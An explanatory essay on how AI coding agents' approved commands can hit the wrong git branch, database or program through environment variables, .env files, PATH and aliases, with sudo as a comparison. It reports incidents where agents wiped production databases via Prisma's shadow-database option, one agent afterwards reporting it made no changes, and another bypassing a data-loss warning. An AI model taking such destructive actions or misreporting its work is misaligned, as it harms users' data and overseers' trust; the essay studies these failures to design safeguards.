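### Naming the repository and the branch

The July user's workaround was to stop relying on the tool's directory setting for any command that changes something. `git -C /repo-feature reset --hard origin/feature` runs git as if it had started in `/repo-feature`, wherever the harness started the shell. The command still moves whichever branch is checked out there, which will be the wrong one if someone has switched `/repo-feature` to another branch.

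An inherited GIT_DIR variable can make Git act on another repository even when the command runs in the intended folder. When the variable is set, Git skips its usual search for a repository and uses the one the variable specifies.

`git push origin feature:feature` specifies both the source and destination branches, so it sends the local `feature` to the server's `feature` whatever branch HEAD points to. `git push origin HEAD:feature` specifies only the destination branch, so from `/repo` it would try to send `dev` to `feature`. Since worktrees share their branches, the first command sends the same commit from either worktree. In an unrelated repository it could still send the wrong project's `feature`, so `git -C` is worth adding too.

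For a reset, the command has to check the branch itself. The July user recommended testing the repository and the branch in the same command and stopping on a mismatch. One way to write this, with an invented commit ID, is:

```
unset GIT_DIR GIT_WORK_TREE
test "$(git -C /repo-feature rev-parse --show-toplevel)" = /repo-feature &&
test "$(git -C /repo-feature branch --show-current)" = feature &&
git -C /repo-feature reset --keep 4c1d9e2
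```

The first line clears the variables that could redirect git. The first test is needed even with `git -C`, because it catches a folder that has lost its link to git. If such a folder is inside another repository, git would otherwise find that repository and act on it. The second test stops the command if the folder has another branch checked out, or none.

Unlike the original reset, the last line names a commit ID, which a later `git fetch` can't change, and uses `--keep`, which stops if the reset would overwrite local edits. The branch test is still needed, because `--keep` would have stopped the reset of `dev` in July only if `/repo` had contained conflicting edits.

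Dana has to read four lines for one reset and can't tell from `4c1d9e2` what the commit contains. The agent also has to write the checks correctly every time. A simple rule that matches commands beginning with `git reset` won't match this one, which is inconvenient if the rule allows resets and unsafe if it blocks them.

### The gap after the check

The tests run after Dana approves, so they catch any branch switch that happened while the prompt was open. Another process could still switch the branch between the second test and the reset, but that gap is normally a fraction of a second, while a prompt can wait for minutes or hours. Giving each agent its own worktree makes such a switch much less likely, because other agents then have little reason to run `git checkout` there.

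Git can close the gap completely for some operations. According to Git's manual, `git update-ref refs/heads/feature NEW OLD` moves `feature` to the commit NEW only if it still points to OLD. The command names the branch, so HEAD doesn't matter, and no other git process can move the branch between the comparison and the update. However, the command moves only the pointer. If a worktree has `feature` checked out, its files stay at the old commit, and updating them takes another command, which has the same kind of gap.

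Forced pushes have a similar option. `git push --force-with-lease=feature:OLD origin feature:feature` overwrites the server's branch only if it still points to OLD. The shorter form, `--force-with-lease`, compares the server's branch with the local record of it. According to Git's manual, a background `git fetch` defeats this protection because it updates the local record to include commits that nobody has looked at. Agents in parallel worktrees share that record, so a fetch by any one of them defeats the protection for all of them.

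## Database commands that took their target from an environment variable

After a bad `git reset`, the old commits usually remain in the repository and can be recovered through the reflog. Databases have no equivalent by default, so when a command drops a table, the rows are gone unless someone has set up backups, and small projects often have none.

To reach a database, a program needs an address such as `postgresql://dana:secret@db.example.com:5432/shop`, which contains a user name, a password, a server and the name of a database on it. Developers don't want a password in their code, so they usually store the whole address in an environment variable, often called DATABASE_URL. That's sensible, but it means the command a person reads before approving it doesn't show which database it will act on.

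### How the address reaches the command

Suppose Dana's project uses Prisma, a toolkit for managing a database from JavaScript and TypeScript. An agent proposes `npx prisma db push`, which changes a database's tables to match a description in the project. The command doesn't include the database's address, which is set in the environment variable `DATABASE_URL`. Dana may have exported this variable in the terminal before starting the agent, in which case every command the agent runs inherits it. Or the address may be in a `.env` file, a text file with lines like `DATABASE_URL=...`, which Prisma reads after it starts.

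An agent can also write the variable into the command, as in `--url "$DATABASE_URL"`. The shell then replaces the name with its value before it starts the program. Dana can see that the command uses an address, but not which one. The order of these steps can even make a line misleading:

```
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://localhost/test some-tool --url "$DATABASE_URL"
```

Bash expands `$DATABASE_URL` before it applies the assignment at the front of the command. The tool therefore inherits the test address as an environment variable but receives the old value, which could be the production address, as its `--url` argument.

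When a variable has several possible sources, each tool has its own rules. According to Prisma's *Environment variables*, its command-line tool looks for `.env` files in this order:

1. the project's root folder (`./.env`)
2. the folder of the schema file named with `--schema`
3. the folder of the schema file named in `package.json`
4. the `prisma` folder

If the root `.env` file and one loaded later both define `DATABASE_URL`, Prisma stops with an error, which is much better than silently picking one. For variables already set outside these files, Prisma's documentation refers readers to dotenv, a library that loads `.env` files and keeps existing values by default. So if a developer has already exported the production address, an agent can open `.env`, find the test address, and still run `db push` against production.

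Prisma 7 no longer loads `.env` files automatically. Prisma (2025) made this change to prevent accidental loading, and projects now load the file explicitly with `import 'dotenv/config'` in their configuration. The import is visible to anyone who reads the configuration, but by default it still loads `.env` from the working directory. A harness that stores a hash of the environment with each approval would miss an edit to that file, because the program loads the file only after starting.

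Sometimes a safeguard changes one environment variable while the program reads its database address from another. In *Postgres data loss in development*, a case that involved no agent, a user of the web framework RedwoodJS describes a development database that kept losing all its rows when files changed. RedwoodJS protects real data during tests by replacing DATABASE_URL with the address of a test database. The user had switched the project to POSTGRES_PRISMA_URL, so the replacement had no effect and the tests emptied the development database.

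The variables can also change between approvals. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) describes a Cursor flaw, fixed in version 2.3, that let environment variables change without a prompt and so alter trusted commands.

### A production address in a leftover worktree

Wisp sells software for publishing blogs. At some point before July 2026, a user logged back in to its product and got a brand-new account, because the production database had lost its data. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces the loss to a Claude Code session in a throwaway git worktree on a developer's machine. The worktree still had a `.env` file with owner-level production credentials, which nobody had cleaned up after an earlier debugging session. The agent ran this command, shown here on two lines:

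```
npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
    --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

A migration is a saved set of SQL statements that changes a database's structure. Running a project's migrations in order should produce the same structure as the live database. The command checks this by comparing their result with the database at `--to-url`. Prisma finds that result by running all the migrations in a scratch database, called the shadow database, and inspecting the tables.

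Normally, Prisma creates the shadow database and deletes it afterwards. Some hosting companies don't let users create databases that way, so Prisma also accepts the address of an existing one and resets it before running the migrations. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns users not to give the shadow database the same address as the real one, because that might delete all their data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, adds that Prisma resets the database without prompting.

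In Wisp's command, the database to inspect and the database to wipe were the same.

Seconds before running the command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy and that it had made no changes. The command's output may have encouraged this mistake. If Prisma rebuilt the tables before it read the target, it compared the migrations with a database it had just built from them, and would have found no difference. This is a guess, because Wisp doesn't give the output.

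Wisp presents good evidence that the data was lost because something dropped and rebuilt only Prisma's tables. Prisma's list of applied migrations had disappeared, which deleting rows from the other tables wouldn't explain. Postgres, the database software, had no row estimates for the business tables, as is normal for new tables, and its counters showed almost no deleted rows. Another part of the same database, which Prisma didn't manage, still had months of data.

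Wisp then searched nearly 2,000 Claude Code transcripts for destructive Prisma commands and found one session from the right time. In the transcript, the command ran at 14:32:39 UTC, 72 seconds before the first new user record was created in the empty database at 14:33:51. Wisp treats this match as proof of its account. I would put more weight on the state of the tables, since a user could have logged in at any time after the wipe, but the short interval leaves little room for another cause.

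### Did anyone approve it?

Wisp published a second post about the loss, *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database*. Both posts refer to an original incident report for the technical details, and neither mentions an approval prompt. Someone may have approved the command, a standing approval may have covered it, or the session may have run without prompts. Wisp had to search all those transcripts to find the command, so if someone approved it, they evidently didn't connect it with the missing data.

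The posts also differ on how the agent got its access. In the forensic post, the agent never looked for production credentials but inherited them from the leftover file. In the other, Wisp writes that Claude Code had earned trust on staging and then received production access. Both could be true if someone had put the address in the worktree on purpose and then forgotten it. But if the developer knew during this session that the agent could reach production, the context wasn't hidden and the loss shouldn't be called drift.

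Wisp's new rules require agents to show the exact text of certain Prisma commands, including `migrate diff`, and wait for written confirmation. This might have worked here, because a reader who knew what a shadow database was would have seen the same variable in both places. The rules are in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the model, so they depend on the agent following them.

### Would the command otherwise have hit a local database?

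Wisp claims that without the stray `.env` file, the same command would have targeted a local database and done no damage, but the logged text makes this doubtful.

The shell fills in `"$PROD"` before Prisma starts, so Prisma's own loading of `.env` can't have supplied the value. Something must have put the production address into PROD first. Claude Code doesn't keep variables from one command to the next, so this probably happened either in the same shell call, in a part that Wisp left out, or in the environment that Claude Code passed to its commands. What would have happened without the production `.env` depends on which it was:

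- If the agent copied DATABASE_URL from `.env` into PROD, a missing file would have left PROD empty, and Prisma would most likely have stopped with an error.
- If it copied the value from a `.env` file with a local address, the command would have wiped the local database. Wisp's claim is then right about the target, although the developer would still have lost any local data.
- If PROD came from somewhere else, the command would have wiped production with or without the `.env` file.

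The agent also seems to have known which database it was using, since it used a variable called PROD and its report afterwards was about "Prod". It was wrong about what the command does to a shadow database, and a cleaner worktree wouldn't have corrected that.

Both options have the same value, so the command wipes the database it was supposed to inspect, whatever PROD contains. If PROD had held a staging address, the command would have wiped staging. By the test from the first section, this is mainly a wrong command, because it would have done damage in any context the approver could have had in mind. The leftover credentials turned what might have been an inconvenience into the loss of customers' data.

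Wisp's main remedy is to give the agent a separate Postgres account that can read tables but not drop them, and to keep the owner's address out of the working directory. The agent's worktree gets its own `.env` file with the read-only address. Wisp advises against linking to the main `.env` file, because that would bring back the owner's credentials. If the agent could reach only the read-only credentials, Postgres would have refused to drop the tables, however PROD got its value and even if everyone involved thought the command was harmless.

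### The same option on Railway

People make this mistake without agents too. The support forum of Railway, a hosting company, has several requests for help after the same Prisma command. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps (2026) reported a version that ended in `--shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL"`. That version compared the migrations with a file in the project instead of a live database, so the shadow database was the only database in the command. DATABASE_URL contained the production address. The user lost about nine months of records and had no backups. Railway's staff replied that they don't restore data after actions that users start themselves.

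A reader can't tell from the command's text which database it will wipe. On a laptop where DATABASE_URL points to an empty test database, the command is harmless and gives the right answer. A careful reader might still object, because DATABASE_URL normally holds the address of a project's main database, which is a bad choice for a scratch area. But even that reader couldn't tell whether the main database holds a developer's throwaway data or a company's records.

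It isn't clear whether this was drift. The user called the choice of address accidental. If they thought DATABASE_URL pointed to a test database, the context was hidden from them and this was drift. If they knew it pointed to production and had forgotten that Prisma wipes the shadow database, the command itself was wrong.

After the wipe, the user tried to rebuild the tables with the project's migrations, but this failed at a migration that adds an index to a table called `Task`, which didn't exist. Prisma would presumably have failed at the same point when it ran the migrations in the shadow database, which may be why this database ended up with no tables, while Wisp's had new, empty ones.

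Three more users gave the same option their production address by mistake. yousefnijim (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, describes 37 tables that still existed but were empty. azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, was left with no tables. yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, had one backup, made after the wipe. None of these users mentions an agent. Forum posts can't show how common the mistake is, but they show that it can happen in experienced-looking projects, including one with 66 migrations.

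### An address that nobody recognizes

Putting the literal address in the command, where the approver can read it, solves the problem only if the approver recognizes the address.

jersonch1 (2026), in *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, was setting up a demo environment, separate from the live system that a salon business in Peru was using. The user copied what they believed was the address of the demo database, but it was the production one. About five minutes later they ran `prisma migrate reset --force`, which wipes a database and rebuilds it, and then filled the result with demo data. Railway had no backup to restore.

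The addresses in these forum posts look very much alike. Each server name is an ordinary word followed by `.proxy.rlwy.net`, and the database name, where users give it, is always `railway`. Nothing in such an address distinguishes a demo from a live business. A name like `salon-production` would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake.

An approval prompt should show only the server and the database name, because the full address contains the password. Replit, which runs an online coding service, similarly advises users who want to check whether two variables lead to the same database to compare the server part themselves and not paste the full value into a chat. It also notes that one database can have two valid addresses, one of them with `-pooler` added to the server's identifier.

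This makes it harder to check commands automatically. Prisma could have stopped Wisp's command by comparing the two addresses and refusing to run if they matched. But if the agent had used the pooled address for one option and the direct address for the other, the strings would have differed and the command would have passed the check. The command from bushmasterhtps has only one address, so the tool would have had to compare it with the project's configuration.

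### Production access given on purpose

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, wiped a live database at Supabase, another hosting service. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent was repairing a personal project's database structure and ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production database's address given as the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

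The command was given the wrong argument, so this was not drift. The developer had given the agent production access, and nothing in the account suggests that the address changed or turned out to be a different one. An approval tied to that exact address would have let the command run. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), a security vendor's article about what appears to be the same incident, reports that the developer told the agent to run whatever commands it needed, which would mean the developer consented to the command before the agent wrote it.

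The table compares the commands by what a careful reader could have learned from them.

| Case | Value given for the shadow database | What the text reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Wisp | `"$PROD"`, also used as the database to inspect | The command wipes the database it inspects, probably production |
| bushmasterhtps | `"$DATABASE_URL"` | The command wipes some database, probably the project's main one |
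| azarapersi | The production address | The target, if the reader recognizes the address |
| AI Incident Database, Opus 5 | The production address | The same, if the agent wrote the address out in full |

### The loss of 87 tables

Madden describes another case, citing a bug report in Claude Code's public issue tracker. Someone asked for a change to one field, and the agent dropped 87 tables. Madden gives two reasons. The `.env` file pointed at production, and nothing in the tool checked this. The agent also ran into a warning about data loss, and in such cases Prisma's error text included the option that would bypass it, such as `--accept-data-loss`.

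These reasons call for different remedies. If the developer believed that `.env` held a development address, the loss resulted from drift, and an approval prompt naming the server could have prevented it. If they knew it was a production address, the problem was that the agent treated a warning as an instruction. Madden doesn't report what the developer believed, what exactly the agent ran, or whether anyone approved it. The post also promotes a new version of Prisma that is supposed to prevent such losses, so I'd treat the case as plausible but not well documented.

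Even a reader who saw `--accept-data-loss` in the prompt might reasonably have approved the command, because developers use that option on development databases, where losing data is often fine.

### Prisma's earlier safeguards

Before version 8, Prisma tried to make its existing commands safer. *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that `migrate reset` would detect popular coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and require explicit confirmation. According to Prisma's documentation, the agent has to warn that the command destroys all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask for consent. Once the user consents, the agent records this in an environment variable and reruns the command.

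Asking whether the database is for development or production is right, because it makes somebody look at the context. But the agent may answer from the wrong `.env` file, and the tool relies on the agent to report consent honestly. The announcement covers `migrate reset` but doesn't mention `migrate diff`, the command that wiped the databases at Wisp and Railway.

Version 7 then removed the options that those commands used. Prisma's *diff* lists `--to-url` and `--shadow-database-url` among the removed options, so the commands from 2026 must have run on version 6 or older. In version 7, the closest equivalent to Wisp's command is:

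```
npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-config-datasource
```

Both addresses now come from the project's configuration, which usually reads them from environment variables. An agent can no longer type the production address into the wrong option, but it can still put it in the wrong variable, and the approver sees even less than before. For some other commands, Prisma brought back a `--url` option in version 7.2 after users complained, so an agent can again name the target of `db push` in the command.

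### Prisma 8's version marker

Prisma 8 goes further by having no reset command and no shadow database. It doesn't need a shadow database because it plans a migration by comparing two saved descriptions of the structure, without connecting to any database. This removes the cause of the Wisp, Railway and Opus 5 losses, which was an option that wipes whatever database the user supplies. I think this is the most valuable change Madden describes.

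The version marker deals with migrations that run on the wrong database. Each database stores a record of the structure it currently has, and each migration declares the version it starts from and the version it produces. Madden explains that Prisma compares the two before it changes anything:

migration *m* runs on database *d* only if marker(*d*) = start(*m*)

This check can miss a wrong `.env` file or a wrong address, although Madden lists both among the mistakes it always stops. The marker identifies only a version, so it doesn't distinguish staging from production when both are at the same version.

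Suppose both of Dana's databases are at version 7, and an agent has written a migration to version 8 that deletes the column `old_price`. Dana wants to try it on staging. The `.env` file has the production address, so Prisma reads the marker in the production database, finds version 7, and runs the migration there. This deletes the prices in that column and breaks the live website, which still uses it. Prisma 8 also checks before each step that the database has the expected structure, but production has the same structure as staging, so those checks pass too.

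The marker would have helped if the two databases had been at different versions. With staging at version 8 and production still at version 7, Prisma would reject Dana's migration to version 9 on production. But the two databases usually match just after a release, which is when a team first tries its next migration on staging.

Prisma 8 labels each step of a migration as destructive or not, so a reviewer would see that this step deletes a column. Dana would still have approved it, because the plan was to delete that column on staging.

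`db update` is a quicker command for development databases. When an agent runs it and the change would destroy data, the command refuses and lists the destructive operations. The agent can then accept them by running the command again with `-y`. Madden writes that `-y` accepts only the operations in the current plan. If the second run draws up a new plan, and DATABASE_URL has changed since the first, the agent accepts a list that nobody has read. Prisma could prevent this by having `-y` take an identifier for the plan and database that the first run examined.

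A team could store a label, `staging` or `production`, in each database and have the migration tool refuse to run unless it matches the label in the command. The tool would have to read the label over the connection it uses for the migration, because a separate check might load a different address. Teams often refill staging with a copy of production, which would replace the `staging` label with `production`, so somebody would have to correct it each time.

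None of this restrains an agent that connects to the database without Prisma. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with the production credentials from running arbitrary commands. To address this, Prisma plans a service that would take a backup and then run migrations for the agent, so that the agent never has the database address. The agent would still need a token for that service, and someone would have to check that the token belongs to the right project.

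## PATH, aliases and how sudo fixes which program runs

The shell uses the first word of a command to determine which program to run. In `python manage.py migrate`, that word is `python`. Two shells on the same machine can run different programs for the same name, and an agent's commands often run in a different shell from the one its user types in.

### How Bash finds a program

GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution* and GNU's *6.6 Aliases* together give the order in which Bash handles a bare command name:

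1. While reading the line, Bash checks whether the first word is an alias. If so, it puts the alias's text in place of the word.
2. It looks for a shell function with the resulting name.
3. It looks for a built-in, which is a command such as `cd` that is part of Bash itself.
4. It checks a table of program locations that it remembers from earlier commands.
5. It searches the folders in PATH from first to last and runs the first program it finds with that name.

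A name with a slash in it, such as `/usr/bin/python`, skips all of this.

The remembered locations can go out of date. Suppose Dana's shell has already run `/usr/bin/python`, and an install script then puts another `python` in a folder that comes earlier in PATH. The shell keeps running the old one until something, such as a change to PATH, clears the remembered location. `which python` reports the new one, because `which` is a separate program that searches PATH afresh. `type python` is more reliable because it uses Bash's own tables. Outdated locations matter for Anthropic's Bash tool, which has a long-lived shell, but hardly at all for Claude Code.

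On Windows, Command Prompt searches the current folder before PATH, so changing directory can also change which program runs. PowerShell doesn't do this, and Linux shells search the current folder only if PATH includes it.

### Why an agent's shell may ignore aliases

A shell is interactive when a person types into it. A harness usually starts a non-interactive shell, with something like `bash -c '<command>'`. Bash doesn't expand aliases there unless the `expand_aliases` option is on. This default is sensible because scripts would otherwise behave differently for users who had redefined `rm` or `ls`.

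`bash -c` also normally reads no startup files, apart from one named in the variable BASH_ENV, according to an answer in *bash profile seems not to be loaded when c option is present*. Zsh, the default shell on Macs, does expand aliases in non-interactive shells, but it doesn't read `.zshrc`, where most people define them.

The timing of alias expansion can also mislead a reader. Take this line:

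```
alias rm='rm -i'; rm notes.txt
```

The `-i` option makes `rm` ask before it deletes, but this line deletes the file without asking, even though it appears to set up the confirmation and then use it. Bash reads the whole line before it runs any of it, so the alias doesn't exist yet when Bash reads the second `rm`.

### One migration, two Pythons

`manage.py` is the command script of a project built with Django, a Python web framework, and `migrate` brings the database's tables up to date. Suppose Dana's machine has a general Python in `/usr/bin`, and the shop project has a virtual environment, which is a folder with its own Python and its own installed packages. Activating the environment puts its `bin` folder at the front of PATH:

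```
Before   PATH=/usr/bin:/bin
         python -> /usr/bin/python

After    PATH=/home/dana/shop/.venv/bin:/usr/bin:/bin
         python -> /home/dana/shop/.venv/bin/python
```

Usually the mistake does no damage, because the general Python doesn't have Django and the command stops with an error. It's more dangerous when both Pythons have Django, because `migrate` applies the migrations of every package the project uses, including Django's own, and takes them from whichever Python is running. For example, Django 3.1 added a migration that lengthens the first-name column of the user table from 30 characters to 150. If the project uses Django 3.0 and the general Python has 3.1, running the command before activation changes a table that the project's own version would have left alone. Lengthening a column does little harm, but another package's migration might delete one.

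An agent can easily run the wrong `python` if it runs `source .venv/bin/activate` as one command and `python manage.py migrate` as the next. In Claude Code, the second command starts with the old PATH, for the same reason that the exported KUBECONFIG was lost in the first section. Anthropic tells users to activate the environment before they launch Claude Code, or to put the setup in a script that the variable CLAUDE_ENV_FILE points to.

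Dana can also avoid the lookup by asking for `/home/dana/shop/.venv/bin/python manage.py migrate`. Python uses its own location to find the right packages, so this works without activation. But PATH doesn't change, so if the script starts another program by its bare name, that program still comes from the old folders.

### Cursor's own copy of Node

In spring 2026, Cursor changed which program ran when its agent used the command `node`. (Node runs JavaScript outside a browser.) The user in *Agent shell uses stale Node version vs active terminal* had Node 24.14.0 in the terminal, but the agent's `node -v` printed 20.18.2. The project needed at least 22.12.0, so the agent's build failed. The agent then told the user to upgrade Node, although the version in the user's terminal was already new enough.

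Cursor's staff explained that the editor's server put the folder containing its own Node at the front of PATH, and the agent's shell inherited this. They suggested choosing the right version in a startup file or setting PATH in the container's configuration. Neither worked, because the server put its folder first again after the startup files had run. A user could therefore find the right setting in `.zshrc` while the agent still ran Cursor's Node.

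post4k, in *When agent checks node version it outputs its own sandboxed version*, reported the same fault on Windows in May, and this time staff replied that they had merged a fix. In the April thread, the version requirement made the problem visible. A project that accepts both versions would have built without complaint, using a Node that its owner never chose.

In a later, more obvious fault, the agent in version 3.12.29 often couldn't find even basic tools such as `tr` and `basename`, according to *Agent Shell tool runs with empty PATH*. Staff traced this to the way Cursor restored a saved zsh environment, and expected a fix in version 3.14. An empty PATH is safer than one that leads to the wrong program, because most commands fail to run, but the agent kept rewriting commands that were already correct. Wrapping a command in `zsh -lic '...'` got around the fault. However, the wrapper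 can change which program an approved command runs, because it starts an interactive login shell, which may have a different PATH and will load Dana's aliases.

The saved environment explains much of the confusion about startup files. In *Cursor terminal documentation missing non-interactive agent shell configuration guidance*, staff explain that Cursor first reads `.zshrc` and saves a snapshot of the shell's state. It then runs each command in a fresh non-interactive shell, which reads only `.zshenv`. They recommend `.zshenv` for tools that must be available when a command runs.

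Changing PATH in `.zshenv` didn't work for LaurenLeite, in *Agent shell tool doesn't source login shell, causing pre-commit hooks to fail*, because Cursor restored the snapshot after zsh had read the file and overwrote the changes. LaurenLeite instead used a hook that adds an `export PATH=...` to the front of every shell command. This puts the right folders first, but the command that runs is no longer quite the one the agent wrote. The posted hook also returns "allow" for every shell command, so anyone who copies it should check that approval prompts still appear.

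### Deleting a file with and without an alias

Plain `rm notes.txt` deletes the file immediately and permanently, as OSTechNix's *aliasing rm command is a bad practice* explains. Many people therefore define `rm` as an alias for `rm -i`, or for a program that moves files to a trash folder. If Dana has used such an alias for years, `rm notes.txt` in an approval prompt will look recoverable, but an agent's shell without the alias will delete the file permanently.

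Wu (2026), in *Why alias rm=trash Cannot Stop an AI Agent from rm -rf*, concludes that this is normal because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands through non-interactive shells. The supporting test, `zsh -c 'alias'`, listed two built-in aliases and none of the user's own, but it ran in a fresh zsh rather than the shell that either agent sets up.

As the first section noted, Claude Code applies the aliases in the user's startup file, and Anthropic's documentation is better evidence of this than Wu's test. Some aliases may still be missing, though. Ubuntu's standard `.bashrc`, for instance, stops near the top if the shell isn't interactive, and Claude Code reads the file from a non-interactive shell, so it could miss aliases defined further down. It would also miss an alias that Dana only typed at a prompt, which lasts only for that terminal session, according to an MIT help page.

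Codex seems to work similarly. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists a feature, on by default, that saves a snapshot of the user's shell environment. A code change, *feat: add sourcing of rc files to shell snapshot (#9150)*, makes the snapshot script read `.zshrc` or `.bashrc` first. According to *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (2026), Codex takes the snapshot when a session starts and then applies the saved aliases, functions and variables to each command. If so, an alias that Dana deletes from `.zshrc` at noon still affects a session that began that morning.

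Pi, a smaller coding agent, takes the opposite approach. Pi's *Shell Aliases* states that Pi runs `bash -c`, so aliases are off unless the user configures a prefix that enables expansion and loads a file of aliases before each command. Pi's *Configure shell commands* states that Pi joins the prefix and the command with a newline. The newline is essential because with a semicolon the aliases would load too late to affect the command.

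The best way to find out what `rm` runs in the agent's shell is to have the agent run `type rm` as a separate command. The check is worth repeating after an update because these products often change their shell setup. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code also deliberately replaces `find` and `grep` in the agent's shell with built-in versions of two other search tools, bfs and ugrep. The replacements are meant to behave like the originals, but an approver who first tries a `find` command in their own terminal is testing a different program.

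Aliasing `rm` to `rm -i` gives little protection, even when the agent's shell has the alias. Agents often write `rm -rf build`, which the alias turns into `rm -i -rf build`, and the later `-f` cancels the `-i`. If the agent leaves out the `-f`, `rm` prompts for confirmation, but nobody is there to answer. With no input, GNU `rm` keeps the file and still returns a success status, so the agent may believe it deleted the file.

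Wu's replacement for the alias has two main parts. A hook checks each command before it runs and blocks the common ways of deleting files, including calling `rm` by its full path. Wu tried the hook on 39 sample commands, 25 of which it was supposed to block. As a backup, a substitute `rm` in a folder early in PATH moves files to the trash. The substitute works in shells that ignore aliases, but Wu adds its folder to PATH in `.zshenv`, where Cursor overwrote LaurenLeite's changes.

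### What sudo fixes

`sudo` is a Unix program that lets permitted users run permitted commands as another user, usually root, the administrator account. It dates from around 1980, so its developers have had a long time to deal with misleading PATHs and inherited variables. An administrator writes the rules in a file called `sudoers`. The syntax comes from Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of sudo's manual. For Dana, the file might contain:

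```
Defaults  env_reset
Defaults  secure_path="/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin"
dana ALL = (deploy) CWD=/home/dana/shop/web /usr/local/bin/kubectl delete -f app.yaml
```

The last line lets Dana run one command as the user `deploy`, who can change the cluster. When Dana types `sudo -u deploy kubectl delete -f app.yaml`, sudo finds the program and compares its full path and arguments with the rule. If both match, sudo builds a new environment, moves to the `web` folder and starts `kubectl`. Otherwise, it refuses to run the command.

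| Control | Drift it prevents | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute path in the rule | A program with the same name in another folder runs instead | The rule fails when an update or a version manager moves the program |
| `env_reset` | An inherited variable, such as KUBECONFIG or GIT_DIR, redirects the command | Programs lose settings they need, such as DATABASE_URL or a proxy address |
| `env_keep` | With a required value, a listed variable gets through only if it has that value | The administrator has to list every variable that users need |
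| `secure_path` | A changed PATH affects the command or the programs it starts | `sudo python` ignores an active virtual environment |
| File digest | Someone has replaced the program at the approved path | Every update needs a new digest |
| `CWD` | The command runs in the wrong folder | Work in several folders needs several rules |
| Password window | A password typed this morning, or in another terminal, covers a command now | People have to retype it, and unattended jobs can't |

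A rule that lists no arguments allows any arguments, so the protection depends on how much the administrator specifies. Aliases usually have no effect, because the shell expands only the first word, which is `sudo`. But if Dana has defined `alias sudo='sudo '`, the trailing space makes the shell expand the next word too. An alias that expands to `kubectl --namespace partners` would then change the arguments, and sudo would refuse the command because the rule lists them exactly.

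A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents. sudo computes it when the user runs the command, and the rule matches only if the program hasn't changed. But Arch Linux warns that a user who can write to the program may be able to replace it after the check and before it starts, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap again. This affects the Python in Dana's virtual environment, which Dana and any agent running under Dana's account can write to, but not a system program that only root can change. A digest also covers only the program, so the right `python` can still run a changed `manage.py`, which is the problem Hossen measured.

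sudo has an optional answer to programs that start other programs. In intercept mode, it checks each of them against the rules as well. With the harmful Makefile from *Shall We Approve?*, sudo could refuse the `rm` inside `make clean`. It wouldn't notice a program that deletes files itself without starting another one, and the extra checks slow down scripts that run many commands.

### The five minutes after a password

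After a user types a password, sudo accepts further commands without it for five minutes by default. It records the user, the terminal session and the start time of the process that leads the session, so a password typed in one terminal normally doesn't count in another.

This is the sudo control most like a standing approval. It doesn't last as long as Claude Code's saved rules, but it covers more. It expires and applies to only one terminal, but within the five minutes it covers every command sudo's rules allow, in any folder. The password shows that Dana was there recently, not that Dana agreed to this command. If an agent runs in the terminal where Dana has just used sudo, it may be able to run its own sudo commands without a new password.

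An agent also can't type a password. The simplest way around that is the `NOPASSWD` tag, which stops sudo from prompting for one. Sudo still checks the path, arguments and environment, but a person no longer has to be present.

### When sudo clears a variable

Resetting the environment keeps stray values out, but a program that doesn't find a variable often falls back on a default. If Dana has set KUBECONFIG to the staging file and runs `sudo kubectl delete -f app.yaml`, `env_reset` removes the variable and sets HOME to root's home folder. `kubectl` then looks in `/root/.kube/config`. If somebody once saved production settings there, the command deletes the resources in production. Similarly, older versions of Prisma could use the address in a `.env` file if DATABASE_URL was removed.

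The administrator can add a variable to `env_keep` to let it through, and can require a value as well as a name, as in `KUBECONFIG=/home/dana/.kube/staging.yaml`. This only filters the variable and doesn't tie permission to a context. If `KUBECONFIG` contains some other path, sudo drops the variable and runs the command anyway with whatever default `kubectl` finds, whereas protecting Dana would require sudo to refuse to run it.

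`env_reset` starts with an almost empty environment and adds the variables the administrator lists. This is safer than blocking a list of forbidden variables, which can't be complete, and Arch Linux recommends the reset for that reason. According to Debian's *sudoers.5.man*, administrators can't turn it off in sudo-rs, a newer version of sudo written in Rust.

OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes similar settings for Codex. The user can have Codex pass no inherited variables to its commands, or only a core set, then name the variables to include and give PATH a fixed value. These settings correspond roughly to `env_reset`, `env_keep` and `secure_path`. Another option forbids login shells, which could otherwise rebuild PATH from the user's startup files. The drawbacks are also similar. With PATH set to `/usr/bin`, as in OpenAI's example, `python` no longer refers to the one in Dana's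 virtual environment.

Codex can also filter out variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. This helps keep passwords from leaking but does little to prevent drift, because DATABASE_URL and KUBECONFIG, which determine the command's target, contain none of those words.

Codex could also undo this filtering if it restores the snapshot afterwards. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* reports that Codex leaves only PWD and OLDPWD, the variables for the current and previous folders, out of the snapshot, so a variable that Dana exports in `.zshrc` could come back. Dana can test this by having Codex run `printenv KUBECONFIG`, which should print nothing if the filter removed it.

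### Where the comparison with sudo ends

Most developers don't have a rule like Dana's. On an ordinary Ubuntu laptop, the first user may run every command as root, so the rule doesn't limit them to absolute paths or fixed arguments. Permission for all commands also lets them keep the old environment with an option or set variables on the command line. The remaining protection is mainly a set of defaults that a careless user won't override by accident.

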